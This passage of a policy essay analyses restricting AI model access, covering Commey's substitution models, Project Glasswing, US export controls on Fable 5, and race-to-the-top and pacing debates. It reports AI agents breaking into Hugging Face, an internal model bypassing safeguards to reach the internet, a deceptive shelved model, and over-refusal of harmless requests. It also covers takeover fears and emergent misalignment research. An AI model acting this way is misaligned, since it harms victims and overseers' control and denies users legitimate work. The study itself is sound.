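A group's acquisition rate is one divided by the average number of years it needs to get an adequate substitute while the model is restricted. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so these adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, its acquisition rate is the sum of their rates.

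A group with acquisition rate r has a substitute after t years with probability

1 − e^(−rt).

After one year, the probability of having a substitute is 61% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. The group that finds substitutes at a higher rate is more likely to have one at every date, so restriction favours the adversaries if and only if their rate is higher.

If access is restricted, adversaries that use espionage have a 61% chance of having the capability after a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. An immediate release would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for those adversaries and 50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers would gain nearly 100 points, because they have almost no other way to get the capability. Restriction is therefore more effective against opportunistic attackers than against adversaries that use espionage.

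Commey also gives examples in which a release helps adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release would add 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' chance as to the defenders'. A release can also help adversaries more, even when they find substitutes faster, if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Defenders faced a restriction of this kind in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers. OpenAI later identified the main intruder as one of its internal research models,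 running with reduced safeguards. The attacker worked under fewer restrictions than the people responding to it, although Commey points out that a single incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

### When a head start is useful

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. This head start helps only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

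Let m be the defenders' deployment rate (one divided by the average number of years they need to put protection in place), s the adversaries' acquisition rate, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish in time is

m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders beat the adversaries if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either group finishes before the window closes.

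Commey's own example has slow defenders, who need two years on average, and fast adversaries, who need three months. With m = 0.5, s = 4 and a one-year window, the chance is

0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11.

The formula gives a much better result with Commey's baseline rates, m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, under which defenders need about five months and adversaries just over a year. Even a three-month window then has a chance of

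2.5 / 3.45 × (1 − e^(−0.8625)) ≈ 0.42.

| Length of the window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (m = 0.5, s = 4) | Fast defenders, slow adversaries (m = 2.5, s = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 42% |
| 6 months | 10% | 60% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| No limit | 11% | 72% |

In the first case, a longer window achieves almost nothing. Faster deployment would help far more. If those defenders also needed only five months to deploy, a one-year window would succeed 38% of the time.

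### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards. Each policy's score is its benefits minus both the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as dangerous weights that stay in circulation.

Each policy works best under some assumptions. Weights with almost no restrictions work best when misuse by amateurs is very rare, because safeguards then have little to prevent. Open weights with safeguards work best when such misuse is moderate, the head start when it is more serious, and controlled access when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

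Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards won in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider. Nobody has measured the main inputs, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes.

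The analysis ranks policies by harm and benefit. It does not measure the pace of research, because in it the laboratory already has its model and never builds another.

Controlled access protects an AI company's subscription income whether or not the resulting delay makes anyone safer, so the company may restrict a model for longer than is good for society.

### Do rival laboratories have other routes?

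Commey's first point applies fairly well to competition between laboratories. For a laboratory near the frontier, the best substitute for a withheld model is its own next model. It can also hire researchers, read papers and buy access to other companies' models, so withholding one model delays it only to a limited extent. A university group or small company that can't train a large model has to wait until somebody releases one.

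Suppose a large rival would need six months on average to get a comparable model by other means, and a small developer two years. Their acquisition rates are then 2 and 0.5 per year. Six months after the leader finishes its model, the large rival has a 63% chance of having a substitute and the small developer a 22% chance. Releasing the model would have raised both chances to 100%, so withholding it lowers the large rival's by 37 percentage points and the small developer's by 78. The large rival is also more likely to advance the frontier, so restriction holds back developers who are far behind more than it slows progress in the most capable models.

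The comparison between hackers and AI laboratories has limits. A hacker needs a tool that is good enough for a particular job, and may not care that a better one exists. But a laboratory has to keep up as the best models improve, so an inferior substitute can leave it behind. A rival with a comparable product may even benefit when a leader withholds its model, because customers may buy the rival's instead.

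Commey also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. In the AI industry, one company's release gives every group a substitute at once, and it can undo the effect of another company's restriction in a day.

### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company wanted defenders to fix such flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model.

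The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

Four of the launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) build AI models themselves. They received Mythos Preview for security work and could not necessarily use it to train competing models. But the restriction shut out small developers more completely than it did some of Anthropic's largest rivals.

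The public waited 63 days for a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, and Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted. By then, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to anyone. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal on some cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI found that this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On its combined index of cyber skills, Epoch AI put the version of Mythos Preview that partners received about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

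That index mostly measures the ability to write exploits, a task for which Mythos Preview had few substitutes. It had more substitutes for finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Epoch AI notes that the organisations were also spending far more on the search. A start-up called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

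Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them at this task mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. This suggests that withholding the model delayed attackers who needed help with exploits much more than those who only needed help finding flaws.

### June 2026: Fable 5 and the export controls

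On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to selected users. It wanted to sell most of the new capability while blocking the dangerous part. Fortune (2026) reported that the price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. The release also came with limits on AI development work, so competitors could not use all of the model's capabilities.

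Crude safeguards allowed ordinary users to get Anthropic's Fable sooner, but biologists had some harmless questions refused. Anthropic later explained that it had started with a very broad filter for biology questions. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order gave few details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic examined a demonstration and concluded that it had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass of their safeguards.

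The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The measure was aimed at foreigners, but it also stopped American businesses and security teams from using the model. Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5 stayed available. If Anthropic was right about the demonstration, an attacker could have switched to one of those without losing anything.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. This makes it unusual among access restrictions, because it could have slowed the developer's own research as well as its customers' work.

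The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use it in late June, according to the German broadcaster DW. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access to both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

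The interruption did not visibly delay Moonshot AI, the strongest Chinese follower, which also had older Claude models to learn from. It announced Kimi K3 just 15 days after Fable became available again.

### Summer 2026: GPT-5.6 in stages

While the controls on Fable were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The purpose was again national security, but this time the government acted before the launch, so nobody lost a tool they were already using.

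Only some customers got GPT-5.6 at first. It is hard to say how long the others had to wait, because the staged release is less well documented than the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Those customers had good alternatives fairly soon, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out in mid-July.

Use of open-weight Chinese models had also surged in the weeks before. Axios links this mainly to customers' efforts to cut costs, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions drove people to Chinese companies.

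### Autumn 2026: Anthropic pauses general releases

In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It had already pushed back some launches.

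This pause on releases is a separate decision from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, though news coverage tended to confuse the two. The training delay has a planned minimum length, whereas the pause lasts until the classifiers improve, however long that takes.

Customers can keep using the models that Anthropic has already released. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give approved security professionals a new model early. In October, it reorganised their access into three tiers, with fewer safeguards blocking legitimate work, and promised to include new models as they appeared.

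Competitors did not stop. Amazon released the weights of Ergo the day after Amodei's announcement, which gave customers with easier work one more alternative.

In June, Anthropic argued that if one laboratory stopped alone, the main result would be a change in who leads (Quartz, 2026). Its later pause is consistent with that view, because a company that stops releasing models can go on improving them. The pause could still slow its research indirectly by taking staff away from capabilities work. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

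Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. That delay affects research directly, unlike a pause that applies only to customers.

### Does restriction give away the lead?

David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, objected to the government's actions in June. He argued that the president had been right to treat AI as a global race and to favour innovation, and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." American restrictions slow American companies but leave Chinese companies free to release any model they like.

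Axios also quoted Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, who said that laboratories had been constantly leapfrogging one another and that this pressure had helped to drive progress. They may feel less of that pressure if they can't release a model when it is ready. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, also quoted by Axios, expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products, and called the news "hugely bearish".

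Events since then offer little support for the fear about money. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the controls, and its share sale in November set a record. Investors seem to have treated the 19-day interruption as a one-off. They might have reacted differently to a rule that delayed every model by six months.

The claim about China is harder to judge, because "the lead" can refer to technology or to the market. A laboratory that restricts access can lose customers, but its best model doesn't get worse. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". A laboratory that loses its commercial lead will lose its technical lead as a result only if the loss lasts long enough to reduce its spending on research.

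Axios also cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If this were true in general, restricting American models would have kept very little from Chinese hackers. But when the British and American governments tested Kimi K3's hacking skills a few weeks later, it did far worse than the leading American models, so restricting those models could still deny attackers some help with exploits.

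Sacks's warning is therefore more persuasive about long, repeated or unpredictable restrictions than about a few weeks' delay to one model, particularly a delay during which the laboratory's research continues.

### Is there enough time for repairs?

The main argument for a head start is that software takes time to repair. Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

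Firefox is a favourable case because Mozilla controls its own code and employs people to maintain it, whereas much other software depends on volunteers. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow, since software developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public record of its findings, which includes minor flaws. Only 9.8% of the flaws had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 8% of the flaws that reached them.

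These figures led the security expert Bruce Schneier to doubt how much the project was achieving. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a fantastic publicity move, criticises Anthropic for withholding details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence partly supports him on finding flaws, but not if his claim extends to writing exploits.

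In Commey's terms, Mozilla has a high deployment rate and the average volunteer project has a very low one. A longer window would help volunteers only if they could also work faster. Anthropic's launch commitments included up to $100 million worth of model use but $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Since finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them, more of the money should probably go to the people who fix them.

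Other developers are also catching up sooner, which leaves defenders less time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. An open-weight model with similar hacking skills arrived about three months later, roughly five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Substitutes can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker also pays for people and equipment, and the cheapest model may need more attempts.

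Commey warns that the gap between two release dates is not the time a particular adversary needs to get a capability. As a rough illustration, though, suppose adversaries need five months on average, so s = 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4, and defenders keep Commey's baseline rate of 2.5.

| Length of the window | Adversaries need about 13 months | Adversaries need 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 36% |
| 6 months | 60% | 47% |
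| 1 year | 70% | 51% |

Faster adversaries reduce the value of a long head start much more than the value of a short one. A three-month head start would still be worth having for an organisation that can patch as quickly as Mozilla. Extending the head start from six months to a year would add only four percentage points, and the public would wait twice as long for the model.

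## Whether aligned models set standards for other developers

A laboratory that restricts its models may lose influence as well as sales. Anthropic has long argued that a careful company with popular models can push its rivals to be more careful too, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. If this works, releasing an aligned model could make the whole industry safer even though it also helps rivals catch up.

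The argument depends on four claims:

1. A careful laboratory has to be competitive before rivals will pay attention to its practices.
2. It can stay competitive only by releasing models.
3. Rivals then copy its safety practices.
4. The copied practices reduce risk by more than the extra competition increases it.

In his November essay, Amodei says that in a race to the top, his company is supposed to set an example that market pressure makes others follow. He denies that the term means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

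### How a practice can spread

Customers can push other developers toward alignment in the commercial sense, because people who are used to a model that follows instructions won't want to pay for one that doesn't. The model has to be released first so that customers can try it. However, they reward only what they notice. A business can check in an afternoon whether a model stays within its task, but it can't see how well the developer guards the weights or monitors the models that the developer's staff use. Customers may also dislike caution. In Thinking Machines' comparison, Claude Fable 5 did best on harmful requests but poorly on harmless ones, which gave rivals a commercial reason not to copy its filters.

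Staff are another source of pressure. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and expensive, but Amodei names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders can't check his account. Careful employers can also lose staff who think they aren't responsible enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly."

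A company that publishes its safety rules gives other developers a template they can use, which saves them much of the work of writing their own. It also shows them that a business can operate under such rules.

Lawmakers can make existing practice compulsory, even for companies that don't care what customers or recruits think. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three state laws that Anthropic supported: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE, both from 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, from 2026. Anthropic wanted such laws to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents.

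If current practice is weak, writing it into law sets a weak standard. Qi notes that California's SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements but that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 requires disclosure but no tests of quality.

### The spread of scaling policies

The best-known example of one laboratory's practice spreading to others is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous and committed the company to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Other factors also influenced these companies during that period.

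| Date | Document | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The evaluator now called METR was helping to develop the idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks |

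OpenAI's framework shared Anthropic's basic idea but was not a copy. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised it for setting separate danger thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further.

Anthropic probably made these frameworks appear sooner and look more alike. A government that asks companies for a safety policy is more likely to get one if a competitor has already written a usable example. But the dates can't show how much Anthropic contributed, because the summits would have led to some kind of document anyway. Governments also kept pressing companies afterwards. OpenAI's progress report for the next summit, in Paris, described its safety arrangements, including a board committee with the power to delay a release (OpenAI, 2025).

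METR sells no models, so its role is also evidence against the claim that only a competitive laboratory can have influence. Anthropic, however, could show that a company can follow such a policy and still make money, which METR could not have shown by itself.

### Why the promise to pause didn't last

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. That argument is hard to reconcile with a strong race to the top, because rivals who reliably copied Anthropic's restraint would soon have joined a pause. Both main rivals had published safety frameworks by then, but Anthropic evidently did not expect them to stop when it did.

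One developer's weak safeguards can also lower standards at others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) covers harms as severe as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Even so, if every company had such a clause, the company with the weakest safeguards could lead all the others to weaken theirs.

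Voluntary promises last only if others are likely enough to detect a breach. In the earlier example of two companies planning a launch, each earned 50 if both waited and 40 if neither did, while a company that launched early against a patient rival earned 56. Breaking a promise to wait therefore gains 6. Suppose the rival, if it finds out, refuses to wait at the next launch but cooperates again after that. The cheat then loses 10. If the chance of detection is p, the promise is worth keeping when

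10p ≥ 6, or p ≥ 60%.

Outsiders can easily see when a company launches a model, but not whether it shortened testing. In September 2026, Anthropic tried to make its conduct easier to check by committing to "embedded evaluators", people from an outside organisation such as METR who have much the same access as employees. Amodei reports that a later White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If other companies adopt these steps, promises about testing and internal use will become easier to enforce.

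### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

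The decision shows that poor alignment can now lead a major company to give up a planned product. OpenAI's problems with its own models were probably a bigger reason than Anthropic's example. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, after which it paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. These incidents gave OpenAI good reason to reject a deceptive model whatever its rivals were doing. Customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions either.

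The break-in was also one of two reasons Anthropic's Amodei gave for wanting slower progress, the other being AI's growing role in building AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both became more cautious in the autumn of 2026 partly because of the same event, so the timing alone does not show that one was copying the other.

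### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its pretraining loss (lower is better), a clearer case of imitation. Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's record on 22 November. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's comment that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

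Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree not to train models past a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal to limit how far AI could exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

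OpenAI argues that limits on AI's intelligence have to be shared across laboratories so that cautious ones don't fall behind. But in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say in the proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to relying on loss. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's internal capability score.

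| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was much more capable. Pachocki had also acknowledged that loss doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

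Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "z". Suppose one token in 500 contains a "z", and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion. Its loss on such a token is −log(10⁻⁹) ≈ 20.7, which raises the average by about

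20.7 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.041.

OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by 0.156 a year, so this trick would make a model look about three months less advanced.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

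Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be good but less useful than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan's wider set of measures looks better because it would catch a model like o3, but it would be harder to agree on, since each company would have to accept the others' tests of things that are hard to define. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree. As of early December, the two companies had exchanged data and arguments but had not agreed on a limit.

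### Which standards need a released model?

Most of these practices spread through documents. OpenAI could read Anthropic's scaling policy, and Anthropic could respond to OpenAI's loss curve, without either company having to release a model.

| Practice | How rivals learn about it | Does it require a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions reliably | They use the model and see customers' reactions | Yes |
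| Filters and refusals | They use the model or read its system card | Mostly |
| Alignment training methods | They read research papers | No |
| Scaling policies and risk reports | They read the documents | No |
| Embedded evaluators and waiting periods | They read announcements and evaluators' reports | No |

Release still matters indirectly, because it brings in the money that keeps a laboratory near the frontier, and rivals have more reason to copy a successful company than an obscure one. If a company with no customers adopts a rule without losing any business, that is little evidence that a company with millions of customers could do the same. Amodei thinks the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

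A company can be competitive without releasing every model promptly. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public while it sold older models. In June 2026, Amodei called Mythos Preview perhaps the best recent evidence that AI's power and risks are real, and wrote that policymakers had become more open to action. He proposed requiring outside experts to test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, and giving the government power to block dangerous releases. The withheld model may therefore have helped the case for regulation more than another ordinary product launch would have.

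Other developers can copy a laboratory's decision to withhold a model, as a student in Munich did when he decided not to publish his version of GPT-2. A laboratory that always releases its models can't set that example.

### Does withholding leave the market to less careful developers?

Supporters of release also argue that customers will use somebody's model, so it is better if they use an aligned one. American companies' use of Chinese models gives this argument some support. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They called this a security risk and warned that removing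 the models later would take years.

The choice of supplier can make a large difference to safety. If the scores in Thinking Machines' comparison are treated as the percentage of harmful requests refused, GPT-5.6 Sol let through about 18% and Kimi K2.5 about 46%. A business that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Kimi K2.5 without adding its own filters would let through about two and a half times as many harmful requests. The effect on determined criminals would be smaller, since they can already choose the most permissive model.

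However, the committee chairs found that companies chose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Withholding models did not cause this shift, since these companies could already buy Claude or GPT models, and a more powerful and expensive one would not have given them what they wanted. Withholding a frontier model mainly affects customers who need the best performance, and many of them would go to another American laboratory.

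A cheap American model with open weights would be a closer substitute, and the committee chairs want the country to build more of them. Thinking Machines' Inkling complied with about 22 of every 100 harmful requests, so a customer could choose open weights and still get most of the safety improvement. However, rivals can build on the weights, and anyone can train the safeguards away. The market argument therefore supports publishing moderately capable models more than it supports rushing to release the strongest ones.

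### Has the argument served as an excuse?

Critics in the AI safety community think the "race to the top" argument has mostly been used to justify going faster. They point out that several of Anthropic's founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and published evidence that models would keep improving as they got larger, which drew competitors' attention to scaling. The founders then started a second company that competed on capabilities. In the critics' view, a company can be less reckless than OpenAI and still be reckless, and any developer in a hurry could give the same reason for staying at the frontier. The dispute over Claude 3 was partly about these objections.

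Critics also argue that voluntary policies delayed regulation. While promoting its scaling policy, Anthropic lobbied to remove the parts of SB 1047 that would have let California act before a disaster, though it said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member quoted by Axios, made a similar charge against OpenAI. He said the company tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states while its leaders were warning about the dangers of AI.

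Anthropic's defenders reply that AI would have advanced anyway. One early investor argues that the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists. Others say that if everyone who worries about AI refused to work on frontier models, the work would mostly be left to people who worry less, and the delay would be small. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but he believes the company is trying its best.

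Amodei also thinks slowing down earlier would have achieved little. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and act on their own, so researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. This is a reasonable argument about what laboratories could have learned in 2023, but it is less convincing on whether they needed to move so quickly afterwards, since a slower pace would also have given governments more time to write laws.

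Anthropic's defenders and critics both tend to apply different standards to its good and bad influence. If the company has enough influence to change how OpenAI and Google handle safety, it probably also has enough to make them move faster. Defenders who say AI would have developed at the same speed without Anthropic have to explain why rivals copy its policies but ignore its products, and critics who blame it for a large acceleration should accept that its safety practices may have had a large effect too.

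The size of the two effects decides the matter. If copied practices cut the risk of disaster by a fraction a, and added competition raises what remains by a fraction b, the race to the top reduces risk overall only when

(1 − a)(1 + b) < 1.

Suppose the risk would be 20% without the careful laboratory, and other developers reduce it by a quarter, to 15%, by copying the laboratory's practices. If competition then raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20%. An increase of a fifth would bring it to only 18%, which is still an improvement, while an increase of half would bring it to 22.5%.

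Nobody has measured either fraction, but policies and disclosures have spread most easily, and they require little of a company. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, the fraction a is small for everything companies have copied so far. It would be larger if they copied delays and outside checks, and OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules for these. In September, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, saying that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough". Amodei now wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, also in September, arguing that China would not join it.

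## Whether outside access helps safety research keep pace

If companies and governments won't slow AI down much, safety research has to speed up. Outside researchers could do some of that work, but they need models to study. A release that helps rivals may help these researchers too, so its effect on safety depends partly on whom it helps more.

### Why the ratio matters

Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away, and the research needed to handle it safely will take 26 months at the present pace. A release then speeds up capability work by 5% and safety work by 20%. Safety progress relative to capability progress rises by a factor of

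1.20 / 1.05 ≈ 1.14.

The capability now arrives in 24 ÷ 1.05 = 22.9 months, but the safety research takes only 26 ÷ 1.20 = 21.7 months. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Effect of the policy | Capability arrives | Safety research finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months late |
| Capability 5% faster, safety 20% faster | Month 22.9 | Month 21.7 | 1.2 months early |
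| Capability 20% faster, safety 5% faster | Month 20 | Month 24.8 | 4.8 months late |

In the last row, the release speeds up safety research, yet the result is worse. The result can also be worse when capability work slows down. If a ban on outside access slowed capability work by 5% and safety work by 20%, the safety research would finish about seven months late.

However, the ratio leaves out calendar time, and some precautions don't go any faster when more researchers join in. A law that takes 23 and a half months to pass would come into force two weeks before the capability arrives without a release, but almost three weeks after it in the second row's scenario.

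Nobody has measured the real percentages. Safety research also isn't a single quantity, because a hundred papers on refusals can't make up for missing work on monitoring.

### What a hosted model allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, researchers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each token. White-box access covers everything inside the model.

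Any customer of a hosted model has basic black-box access. That was enough for Thinking Machines' comparison of refusals, in which Claude Fable 5 scored only 55.1% on harmless requests. Outsiders could therefore measure how much Fable's caution made it less useful to its users, without asking Anthropic for anything.

Customers can't test a model with its safeguards off, though, and usage limits may keep them from running enough trials. Developers can give chosen evaluators a version without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues note that even then, prompting alone has proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

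### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then unexpectedly began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Prompting the ordinary GPT-4o would not have revealed this effect, because the extra training caused it.

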